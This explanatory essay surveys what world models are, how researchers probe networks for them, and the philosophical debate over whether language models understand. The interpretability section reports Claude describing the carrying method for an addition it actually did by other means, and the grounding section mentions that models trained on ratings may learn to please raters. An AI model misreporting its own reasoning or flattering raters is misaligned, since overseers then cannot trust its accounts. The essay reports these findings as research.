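# How AI systems model the world, and how researchers find out what they have learned

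## What are the two challenges, and what is a world model?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a representation of the states something can be in and how those states change, which a system uses to predict or act. It might represent a board game or a city's traffic. Some engineers build world models deliberately, while other researchers look for them in systems that weren't designed to have one, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. Researchers have long disagreed about whether those systems contain world models and how anyone could tell.

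*AI's challenge of understanding the world*, an essay in *Science* by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2023), describes a Tesla whose owner noticed that it kept braking hard at one spot for no apparent reason. Futurism reported in 2021 that the car, with Autopilot on, went from 35 miles per hour to a full stop in the middle of the road. Beside the road stood a billboard showing a sheriff holding a stop sign, which was a reminder to stop for school buses, according to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*. The car's vision system detected the stop sign but missed what any human driver would recognize without effort, that it was a picture in an advertisement and not a real sign at a junction.

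Mitchell's essay ends with two challenges for anyone who hopes to trust AI. Engineers have to get AI systems to understand the world usefully, and scientists need tools to explain how the systems do it. Meeting the first challenge would not meet the second. A self-driving car might drive correctly past every billboard in the country, but if no one knew why, no one could predict which odd object would make it stop next.

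She was writing in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, and parts of the essay are now out of date. She thought the AI of the day seemed to lack rich internal models of the world and coped badly with problems unlike its training data. AI systems have improved greatly since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, recorded that by 2025 they were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. It also described the models' inner workings as still "poorly understood", so the second challenge is less dated than her assessment of what AI could do.

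### The small-scale model

The idea of a world model is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) broke thinking into three steps. A person translates an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to new ones, and translates the result back, for example by building a bridge or noticing that a prediction came true.

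Craik's favourite comparisons were with machines, such as Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers. It looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations of different frequencies into one that rose and fell as the tide does at a given place. Craik called it a model because its parts stood in the same relations to one another as the parts of the real process, at least in the respects that mattered. He added that any such model is bound to break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates. An organism that carried in its head a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives and prepare for situations before they arose. The main advantage is that it could predict a failure, such as a weak bridge falling under a train, without having to cause it.

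According to Mitchell's essay, people use mental models to predict the results of actions, plan in unfamiliar situations, imagine counterfactuals (what would have happened if things had gone otherwise) and revise beliefs based on experience. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) illustrates several of these uses with a photograph of a diver in mid-air. A viewer infers that there is a pool outside the frame, expects a splash within a second or two, and sees at once that the dive would be catastrophic if there were no water below.

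AI researchers took up Craik's idea early and then largely dropped it. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) traces the story from SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s that used a model of a tabletop of blocks to answer questions such as whether a pyramid can support a block. Programmers had to write such models by hand, and the method failed in messier settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks was arguing that "the world is its own best model". The idea came back when machines began to learn their own representations from data.

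### A world with one ball in it

The term still has no settled meaning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. The technical definitions do share most of their parts, though, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lays the parts out in the standard notation for decisions under incomplete information. At time t the world is in a state sₜ. An agent receives an observation oₜ, which may reveal only part of that state, and takes an action aₜ. For a single environment,

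sₜ₊₁ ∼ p(· | sₜ, aₜ)  and  oₜ ∼ p(· | sₜ),

where the sign ∼ means "drawn from the probability distribution". The first expression describes the transition, the change from one state to the next, and the second describes what the agent gets to see. The agent has no direct access to sₜ. It has only its history of observations and actions, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ).

A world model in the full sense has three components: a set of states S, a map φ from histories to states, and a transition rule T. Given a state and an action, T returns either the next state or a probability for each possible next state.

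In a toy example, a ball sits on a board of five columns and five rows. At each tick of a clock, the ball moves one cell in its current direction. If that would take it off the board, it reverses direction and moves one cell that way instead. Before each tick, a player may press one of four arrow keys to set the ball's direction. After each tick, an observer receives a picture of the board.

The state is the ball's cell together with the direction of its last move. There are 25 × 4 = 100 combinations, but 20 can never occur (a ball cannot have entered the leftmost column by moving right, for instance), so S has 80 members. One picture shows the ball's cell but not its direction, so the map φ needs the last two pictures. If the ball was in column 4 and is now in column 5 of the same row, it is moving right. The rule T then gives the next state. If no key is pressed, the ball turns at the edge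 and moves left, back to column 4.

These components support all four uses on Mitchell's list. Running T repeatedly predicts the ball's position any number of ticks ahead. Running it with different key presses compares plans, and running it from an earlier state with a different key answers a counterfactual question. If someone nudges the ball by hand, the prediction fails, and φ corrects the state using the next pictures. The model can also leave out a lot, such as a flickering background if the pictures had one. This follows the principle in *Physical AI* (2026) that a state has to preserve answers but need not reproduce every observation.

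A lookup table could also predict where the ball ends up. Each entry lists a starting state, a sequence of ten choices by the player, and the cell where the ball ended up. For every case in the table, its answers match the model's exactly. But the player has five options per tick, so there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences from each starting state, whereas T has to cover only 80 × 5 = 400 cases, which takes a few lines of code. Two different sequences that leave the ball in the same cell, moving the same way, have the same future. The model treats them alike, but the table doesn't record that they are equivalent. If nobody ever played with the ball in the bottom row, the table has no entry for it. If someone adds a sixth column, the programmer changes one number in the rule, but every table entry in which the ball turned at the right-hand edge may be wrong.

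A table can be organised around states or around remembered cases, and this difference is what matters. A table of the 400 transitions would be of the first kind, since it is T written out in full. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives an example of the second kind from tic-tac-toe. A table of move sequences could predict the next board perfectly, but calling it a model of the game would not be useful.

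Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) uses the solar system to illustrate a scale of models from Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT. The lowest level is a lookup table. Next is a map of the planets, which can show which one is closest to the Sun but represents only states, not transitions. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, adds the motion. Only a simulator that computes gravity can also work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. Researchers disagree about how far up this scale a model must be to count as a world model, and some arguments about whether a network has one are probably about this definition. Li and colleagues require only that a network represent the current state, and leave actions and their results for later work. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, a world model has to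 predict the next state.

### Networks, activations and next-token prediction

A neural network is a calculation with a very large number of adjustable settings. Numbers go in, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and pass through a series of layers. Each layer contains many small units called neurons, after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the total, for example one that replaces any negative number with zero. For a whole layer,

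a = f(Wx + b),

where x is the list of incoming numbers, W holds the weights, b is a list of constants, f is the fixed function and a is the list of outputs. Those outputs are the layer's activations, and they become the input to the next layer.

After training, a network's weights stay the same for every input, but its activations change with each one. So if the network represents anything about a particular picture or sentence, the activations are the place to look for it.

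During training, an algorithm sets the weights by comparing the network's output with the right answer and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across an immense number of examples. The network can thus learn to detect features that no programmer wrote a detector for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how the first layers of an image network may come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers may combine these into faces or objects.

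For language models, the text itself supplies the right answer. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Most current models use a design called the transformer. For each position in the text, its "attention" mechanism computes how relevant the other available positions are and draws information from them accordingly. Developers then refine the model with further rounds of training, but next-token prediction supplies most of its breadth.

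Suppose the text is "Maria put the key in the drawer and left. The key is in the". A good predictor gives "drawer" a high probability. It could do this by tracking where the key is or by copying the noun that followed "in the" earlier, and the penalty would be the same. Copying the noun is a heuristic, a local rule that works in familiar cases without representing the situation behind them.

### Two things called a world model

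Engineers often use the term for a product. A purpose-built world model is a system designed and trained to predict or generate how an environment changes. Its designers know where the model is in the system because they built it in. Google's Project Genie, released in January 2026, turns a text prompt or an image into a scene that the user can move through, though Mint reported that the simulation begins to deteriorate after about a minute. One purpose of such systems is to give robots somewhere to practise.

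Researchers would have to discover an internal world model, because if one forms at all, it forms inside a network trained for another task, such as predicting text. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that text is a projection of the world, and that a network which predicts it accurately enough is learning a world model. Zhu argues more modestly that text is full of events, actions and their consequences, so training on it may teach a network about transitions even though nobody designed the task for that. Quanta Magazine, however, concluded in 2025 that generative AI systems appear to learn "bags of heuristics", large collections of disconnected rules of thumb. The best-known evidence for world models comes from a network that had seen only lists of moves in the board game Othello, but whose activations encoded the position of the pieces.

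Li and colleagues give the internal sense a precise form. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. Let w be the actual living room, α(w) the camera image, f₁ the first part of the network's calculation, and φ₁(w) the robot's position on a simple floor plan. The network contains a model of that position if there is some simple function g for which

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w),

at least to a good approximation. In words, a simple readout of the activations gives the same position that a person would mark on the plan. The readout g has to be simple, for instance a weighted sum, or else g might be doing the work and the network very little of it. And the formula alone does not show that the network uses the information to steer, which takes a separate test.

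On this definition, a system that its makers call a world model does not necessarily contain one, as Li and colleagues note. A video generator might produce a convincing street from local visual patterns without internally keeping track of a parked car once it leaves the frame. Conversely, a chatbot that nobody markets as a world model might contain several, each covering a small domain.

Its designers cannot settle the matter from its design. They choose the layers, the data and the penalty, but the training algorithm sets the weights, often billions of them and all unlabelled. An engineer can print every number in the network and still not see which, if any, represent the position of the key. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable" to its developers, and gives an example from Claude, the company's own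 language model. To add 36 and 59, Claude ran two calculations side by side, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out its last digit, and combined them to get 95. No one had programmed that method. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. Anthropic's researchers found the real method only by tracing the activations and the connections between them. Other researchers use probes, small models trained to read a chosen fact from a network's activations.

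## What would count as a machine understanding the world?

A probe can show that a network's activations contain information about the world, such as where a key is. Whether the network understands anything about keys depends on what understanding is, and researchers disagree about that. A 2022 survey asked people who work on language processing whether they agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense". *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) reports that of the 480 who replied, 51 percent agreed and 49 percent disagreed. Models have improved a lot since then, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as "deeply divided".

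Some researchers argued that language models showed understanding because, by 2022, the largest ones often matched or beat people on tests with names like "reading comprehension" and "commonsense reasoning". Others replied that a system with no experience of the world, such as a model that uses the word "tickle" without ever having felt one, learns the form of language but not its meaning.

Mitchell and Krakauer describe a case in which a model did well on one of those tests without the understanding that the test's name implies. One item argued that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The task was to pick which of two statements fitted the argument, that stealing a car is a felony or that it isn't. A language model called BERT did nearly as well as people on such items. Then researchers noticed that the presence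 of words like "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they changed the test so that those words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to about the level of random guessing. This was one early model on one test, and it doesn't show that every high score has such a cause, but it does mean that a score alone can't show which of the two camps is right.

Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as based on concepts, by which they mean compact mental models that include causes. Their example is the path from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's gravity, in which each step accounted for the planets' motions more simply. They also suggest that if a system exploits correlations on a scale no human could manage, and its predictions hold up, it may no longer make sense to call the correlations shortcuts. The system might have a different mode of understanding,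 suited to problems with a lot of recorded data, while human understanding works better where data are scarce and the causes are clear. Researchers would have to study the system's internal mechanism to tell whether it is using shortcuts or understanding in a different way, because psychological tests were designed for test-takers with a human memory.

### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) look for that evidence inside the network. They start from the old philosophical idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding by the kind of connection involved, and each tier requires its own structure in the network.

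The lowest level is conceptual understanding, which connects the different ways one thing can appear. For example, a text may name the Golden Gate Bridge, call it the orange bridge in San Francisco, or do either in Korean. Conceptual understanding requires a feature, usually a direction in the space of activations, that all of these inputs activate. A feature for bridges in general would also respond to them, so this one should reach its highest values only for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature must also affect the network's output. Any network that predicts text well will contain quantities that correlate with things in the world, so researchers have to change the feature and check that the output changes accordingly. Anthropic's researchers tested a Golden Gate Bridge feature in one of the Claude models for both specificity and effect on output. Finally, people can misapply a concept,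 so there must be some standard for when it is right or wrong for the feature to activate. Beckmann and Queloz think that training supplies this standard.

State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts in ways that could have been otherwise. Being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means, but Marie Curie did not have to become a physicist. A network can store facts like this in its weights. In an idealised example, b is the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, W is the weights of part of a layer, and

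Wb ≈ 0.9s + 1.0y + 0.8d,

where s, y and d are the directions for "in San Francisco", "completed in 1937" and "designed by Joseph Strauss". Whenever the bridge feature is active, the layer adds these facts to the activations, where later layers can use them.

A stored link can't track facts that change. If Maria leaves the key in the drawer and Tom moves it to a shelf, the network needs a record that it updates as it reads. The clearest example of such a record is in Othello-GPT, the network trained only on lists of Othello moves.

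The highest level is principled understanding, which connects many facts through a rule that generates them. The structure behind it is a circuit, a group of components that together carry out one reusable calculation. For instance, a small network that learned clock arithmetic first memorised its examples, then developed a circuit that also correctly answered sums that were not among those examples. Beckmann and Queloz call this *crystallized* understanding because the circuit stays fixed after training. *Fluid* understanding would mean finding a new principle while working on an unfamiliar problem, and a circuit for clock arithmetic is not evidence of that ability. The puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) test for fluid understanding. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it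 to a new grid.

Networks that learn these structures still use shortcuts. Training rewards a correct prediction regardless of how the network reached it, and a large network can hold many methods. These run in parallel and combine to produce the output, as when Claude added 36 and 59 by two routes. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a Claude model used one pathway that responded to words like "plays" and "sport" and raised the probability of sports in general, including football. A second pathway responded to the name and picked out basketball. Beckmann and Queloz compare the output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and rarely consult one another.

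Researchers found a circuit in a model that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd, for example that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions. There is also evidence that whole models combine general mechanisms with narrower ones. Merullo and colleagues separated the weights that matter for many kinds of input from those that matter for only a few. When they removed the narrow ones, the model largely lost its ability to recite passages word for word and answer factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given.

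People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can also override them and look for a few principles that cover many cases, and that this ability makes someone's understanding worth trusting. Researchers can't tell from a language model's good record on a topic which mechanism produced it, and even if they find a good circuit, the model may not use it for the next answer.

The evidence that such structures exist is strong. Calling them understanding is a further claim that depends on the definition Beckmann and Queloz began with. A sceptic could accept every circuit they describe and still deny that any of it is *about* bridges or physicists.

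### The octopus on the cable

That denial has a long history. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing a word of the language. Ten years later the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad developed the story into a more exact problem, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more symbols, which lead to more definitions. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, calls this an infinite regress. At least some words must get their meaning in another way, almost certainly from the ability to pick out the things they name by sensing and acting. Without such grounding, whatever meaning the symbols have is, in Harnad's words, "parasitic on the meanings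 in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024).

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied it to language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend by them:

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and each pair (e, i) in M joins an expression to an intent that it can convey. To understand is to recover i from e. Since intents concern things outside language, and a model's training text contains only expressions, they argue that the model has nothing from which to learn M.

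They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island, but it is good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to when A wrote in similar words. A finds this meaningful only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, when a bear chases A and she begs for help making a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus can't help her.

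Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" A chatbot of 2026 would give A sensible advice. That counts against the prediction that a system without meaning will be exposed, but it doesn't refute it. Chatbots have learned from far more text than two people's messages, and most developers also train them on pictures and on people's ratings of their answers, so they have learned from more than form. The main claim was also about what form can teach in principle, which a chatbot's good advice doesn't settle.

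Whether a text-only model's representations mean anything depends largely on how meaning is defined. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that if meaning is only reference, the link from a word to a thing, then these representations are meaningless unless something creates that link indirectly. But the logician Gottlob Frege also gave words a *sense*, roughly the way they present the thing, and a model's representations might carry that. One family of replies to the octopus thought experiment develops this idea by treating a word's meaning as its conceptual role, the part it plays in a web of other words and inferences. Nobody has the concept "bachelor" without connecting it to "man" and "unmarried", and text is full of such connections.

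There is evidence that text-only models learn a good deal of the web of relations between words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes experiments in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 the numerical codes for a few colours and asked for the codes of others. GPT-3 did well, which suggests that its representations of colour words were arranged much like the colours themselves. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) responds directly to the octopus argument. A simple linear map can carry a language model's representations of words onto a vision model's representations of pictures, accurately enough to find the right visual concept from the word. Bender and Koller had said that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut if someone showed it one. With such a map, perhaps it could, but someone has to fit the map, normally using some matched pairs of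 words and pictures, and the octopus has no pictures to match with its words.

The weakness of the reply is that the same set of relations can fit more than one world. Suppose a system knows only that there are four directions, that each is a quarter turn clockwise from the one before, and that their names in order are north, east, south and west. Everything it knows stays true if "north" refers to east, "east" to south, and so on. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that matching structure can help determine what a representation is about but cannot do so alone. Words such as "and" and "or" may be exceptions, since their meaning is little more than their role.

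Their own reply is that an internal state represents something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and some process of selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information. Smoke meets only the first condition. The second condition makes error possible. Certain neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges because natural selection kept them for it, so a neuron that fires where there is no edge misrepresents what is there.

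Language models can meet the condition about information indirectly, because the people who wrote the training text were in contact with the world. Most people have only heard or read about enriched uranium, but their thoughts are still about uranium. The condition about function is harder to meet, because predicting the next token is a task within language, and a wrong prediction is only an error about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mostly on the later stage of training in which people rate a model's answers, partly for truthfulness. Whether an answer is true depends on how things are, so this stage can give the model the function of representing the world accurately.

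They also argue that giving a model senses would not be enough. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime, and a network that learns from millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would connect words to sights and movements in great detail. But it would still have learned from a record of other people's interactions with the world, and its representations would have to meet the same two conditions as a text model's.

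Critics have raised several objections to appeals to causes and history. The simplest appeal says that a model's words refer to things because they inherit a history of human use from the training text. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that this risks reducing reference to a chain from an output back through the training data to some human use and then to an object. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that selection can fix what a state represents only if the rest of the system already uses that state in an organised way, so the appeal to selection assumes part of what it should explain. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that the models avoid the grounding problem without solving it, because they work with text to which people have already given meaning. The use of ratings raises a simpler problem, because raters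 reward what they believe, and a model that learns to please them has learned about the world only as far as they are right.

Despite these objections, the octopus argument is weaker than it first looks. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that the argument is strongest if only a causal or informational link to the outside world can give a representation its content. The uranium case suggests that such a link can pass through other people's words, so training on text doesn't by itself rule out representations of the world. But having such representations doesn't establish understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly make no claim that language models understand anything. *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026) argues that language models capture part of the human world model through human text,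 but that a similar world model would probably not amount to genuine understanding.

### Why one domino never falls

*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) disputes the idea that having a world model is the same as understanding the world, though it doesn't deny that AI could understand it.

Their main example is a computer made of dominoes, a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Each domino springs back up a moment after it falls, so signals can run along the rows repeatedly, splitting, joining and looping. The computer tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone stands 641 dominoes in a row at the input and tips the first. The falling dominoes set off loops that check for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and so on. A signal then runs down a row called the divisor stretch if a loop finds a divisor, or down another called the prime stretch if none does.

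Suppose an onlooker asks why a particular domino in the divisor stretch never falls. The explanation is that 641 is prime. A number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which for 641 is a little over 25, and none of the nine primes below 25 divides it. A model that tracks every domino would predict perfectly that this one stays up, but it could only explain this by the neighbouring domino, which stayed up because of its own neighbour, and so on back through the machine, because no pattern of falling that began at the input ever reached this spot. That account is true, but it leaves out the fact that 641 is prime. No domino represents that fact, and a complete record of which dominoes stood and which fell would not include it.

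Mathematical proofs raise the same difficulty. A proof is a series of steps, and a system can track them as states and check that each follows from the ones before. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people won't say they understand a proof until they also know why the steps come in that order and not another. Euclid proved that the primes never run out by supposing a complete list of them, multiplying them all together and adding one. A reader can confirm that no prime on the list divides the result without seeing why anyone would think of building that number. In 1990 Don Zagier proved in a single sentence that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, as 13 is 4 + 9. Many mathematicians find his proof hard to understand even though they can easily check it.

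For physics, Gupta and Pruthi use the philosopher Karl Popper's view that understanding a theory means understanding the problem it was meant to solve. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, electrons keep to certain fixed orbits and jump between them. Someone can easily picture this, and even simulate it, without seeing why Bohr proposed such an odd idea. He was trying to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies. Each orbit has a fixed energy, so an electron that jumps to a lower orbit releases a fixed amount of energy as light, and that amount determines the light's frequency.

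The obvious reply is that the modeller chose the wrong states. The definition of a world model doesn't restrict states to the positions of objects. A model of the domino machine could have just two variables: the number of dominoes at the input and whether that number is prime. Its rule would be that primes send a signal down the prime stretch and other numbers send one down the divisor stretch. This model would predict that the divisor stretch falls for 642 and stays up for 643, without simulating any dominoes. It would also work for an equivalent machine made of something other than dominoes.

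Gupta and Pruthi object that if a state can be anything, including a mathematical property, a strategy or the history of a problem, then defenders can add whatever a world model seems to miss as another state. No example could then count against the idea. They also argue that the states would provide all of the explanation, so the claim that world models capture understanding would mean only that they capture it once someone has put it in.

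The charge is fair when someone adds the state after seeing the example, but weaker when a researcher specifies one in advance. Someone might predict that a network trained on videos of the domino machine represents whether the input is prime, that a probe can read this from the activations for numbers that weren't in its training data, and that changing that representation will change which stretch of dominoes the network predicts will fall. Each prediction could turn out false. The general claim that some world model underlies all understanding can't be tested.

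Part of their argument still holds. The two-variable model predicts what the machine will do, but someone could use it without knowing what the loops are for. It is also unclear which state would hold the reason for the order of Euclid's steps, because that reason involves the goal of the proof and the other routes Euclid might have tried. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that they chose their cases to bring out this gap, and an account based on state-tracking may do better on more ordinary cases, such as knowing where the key is. Understanding an explanation would require different evidence. A system that understood a proof could identify its crucial step, outline its strategy and explain why a step was a natural one to try.

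### The old map and the new one

In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) sets that dispute aside by granting, for the sake of argument, that a network's representation has real content, including abstract facts, and that the network reasons with it. Wu then asks what else this shows the network can do.

In Wu's example, two systems hold the same accurate map of six places, which records which of the fifteen possible pairs are joined by a passage. Both use the same search procedure, which works outward from the starting place one passage at a time and so always finds a shortest route. Neither is a lookup table, since both can find routes that nobody has asked about and that the mapmaker never considered. They agree on every question about which places connect and how to get from one to another.

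Now both systems receive reports about a different site with the same six place names, one report for each of the fifteen pairs of places. The first system records them in a new map, but the second keeps the old map because it has no procedure for making a new one. Suppose the quickest route from A to D ran through B and C at the old site, but a passage joins A and D directly at the new one. The first system takes the passage, while the second still goes through B and C. No question about the old site would have revealed this difference. The model of the ball on the five-by-five board had the same limitation as the second system. When the board gained a sixth column, the programmer changed the rule because the model had no means of doing so.

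Being told a rule is also different from finding one. Wu describes devices with four on-off properties called trigger, gate, shield and charge. A system might read the rule "trigger or gate, and charge" and correctly sort all sixteen possible devices. It has learned something new, and following the instruction may have taken intelligence. Yet the same system might be unable to work out the rule from sorted examples, even though six well-chosen examples are enough to identify it if it is one of the six rules Wu lists. Choosing which examples to ask for and remembering the rule the next day are also separate abilities.

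Wu's argument is a logical one and does not show that any actual network resembles the system with the old map. Having fixed weights does not necessarily make a network like that system, since its activations can change within a single task in ways that amount to learning. But the argument does help in interpreting the evidence. The experiments on Othello-GPT support the claim that it uses a representation of the board to predict moves, but they do not show whether the trained network could learn another game by watching it. Success on ARC puzzles is evidence of finding rules from examples, but some of the systems that solve them combine a language model with a program that generates and checks many candidate rules. In those cases, the success is evidence about the combined system, not the language model alone.

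So "the model understands" can stand for several claims, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The network encodes a fact. | A probe reads the fact from the activations in cases it wasn't trained on. |
| It has a concept of a thing. | One feature responds to many descriptions of the thing, responds most strongly to that thing alone, and changes the output when researchers change it. |
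| Its representation is about the world. | The state carries information that traces back to the thing, and training gave it the function of doing so. |
| It tracks a changing situation. | The encoded state updates after each event, and editing it changes the output to fit the edited situation. |
| It has learned a principle. | Researchers find a circuit that gives right answers to new cases, and those answers fail when they disable it. |
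| It can explain why. | It identifies the key step or the problem being solved, beyond predicting what comes next. |
| It can learn a new rule from a description. | It applies unfamiliar rules correctly after receiving them in full. |
| It can discover a new rule. | It finds and applies unfamiliar rules from observations alone. |

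## How are systems built to model the world?

What a system can learn about the world depends on what engineers train it to predict. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 400 works to sort world models into three types by ability. A predictor forecasts one step. A simulator links these forecasts far enough ahead to guide a decision. An evolver also revises its own model when its forecasts keep failing. Most engineers want at least a simulator, but they disagree about whether it should predict words, pixels, compressed states or the positions of solid objects.

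### Shadows on a page

Ilya Sutskever claims that text is a projection of the world, much as a shadow is a projection of an object. A shadow loses most of the information about the object, but the object still determines its outline, and enough shadows from different angles leave few possibilities for what cast them. Similarly, millions of people have written about glasses breaking, and a network that predicts all their sentences well has to find something the sentences have in common. Sutskever thinks it finds a compressed model of the situations the writers had in mind.

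Zhu points out that predicting text can teach a language model several things, depending on where a sentence breaks off. After "She knocked the glass off the table and it", the model has to predict the result of an action. After "The glass lay in pieces because she", it has to work back from the result to the action. After "To keep the glass from falling, you should", it has to choose an action. Roboticists often set up a separate training task for each of these, whereas ordinary prose includes all three.

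In a 2022 essay in the magazine *Noema*, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, however long it was trained. People can say a lot in a few words because the listener already knows how cups and stairs behave, and most of that knowledge is never written down. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) summarises a related argument of LeCun's that predicting the next word means modelling how people communicate, while predicting video requires a system to deal with objects that persist, move and pass behind one another.

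Text could contain enough information about the world even if next-token prediction is not a good way to extract it. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, October 2026) provides evidence that helps separate these two questions. It describes text models that learn from pairs of observations of the same scene, instead of from how a document continues. Such a model needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-token prediction on the same texts to align equally well with image models. With 109 million weights, it aligned better with two well-known image models than every language model in the comparison, the largest of which had 72 billion weights.

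This result favours Sutskever on the first question, because text alone carried enough information to reproduce much of the structure of pictures. It favours LeCun on the second. But the test measures which scenes resemble each other, and a model could pass it while being poor at predicting what happens when a glass falls off a table.

Text models also tend to provide general information when an engineer needs specifics about one machine. In IBM's *Beyond language*, the engineer Anuradha Bhamidipaty argues that a language model can describe what typically happens when equipment fails, but can't reliably simulate whether a given maintenance decision will make a particular machine fail. IBM sells software for that kind of simulation, so it isn't neutral. Still, text about pumps doesn't include how a particular pump is vibrating this morning unless someone adds the reading.

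### Rehearsing in a dream

Systems that learn to act usually start from sensor readings. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one network to compress each frame of a car-racing game into a few dozen numbers. A second network predicted the next set of numbers from the current set and the driver's action, and a third, very small network steered the car. For a level of the shooting game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs, they trained the third network entirely on the second network's predictions, which they called a dream. It then performed well in the real game.

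Many later systems have a similar layout. Oh writes it as four components, where xₜ is the observation, aₜ the action, zₜ the compressed or *latent* state, and hₜ a running summary of everything so far:

- memory: hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- encoder: zₜ ∼ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- transition: ẑₜ ∼ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- decoder: x̂ₜ ∼ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The encoder computes the current state from the new picture, while the transition model predicts the same state without it. Training reduces the difference between these two states, and also the difference between the real picture and the one the decoder rebuilds. After training, the program can predict future states without new pictures. It starts from one encoded observation and repeatedly feeds the predicted state back into the transition model, along with the next in a series of candidate actions. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called a rollout.

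Suppose a cart has to keep a pole upright, and the encoder has reduced the camera picture to a single number z, the pole's lean in degrees. (Real latent states often have hundreds of numbers, none of them labelled.) If the cart stands still, the lean grows by half at each tick of the clock. Rolling the cart towards the side where the pole is leaning takes off one degree. The learned transition is

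z′ = 1.5z − a,

where a is 0 for standing still and 1 for rolling. The pole now leans by 2 degrees, and the planner tries each action for three ticks. Standing still gives 2, 3, 4.5 and 6.75. Rolling gives 2, 2, 2 and 2, since 1.5 × 2 − 1 = 2. The goal is to keep the lean small, so the planner chooses to roll.

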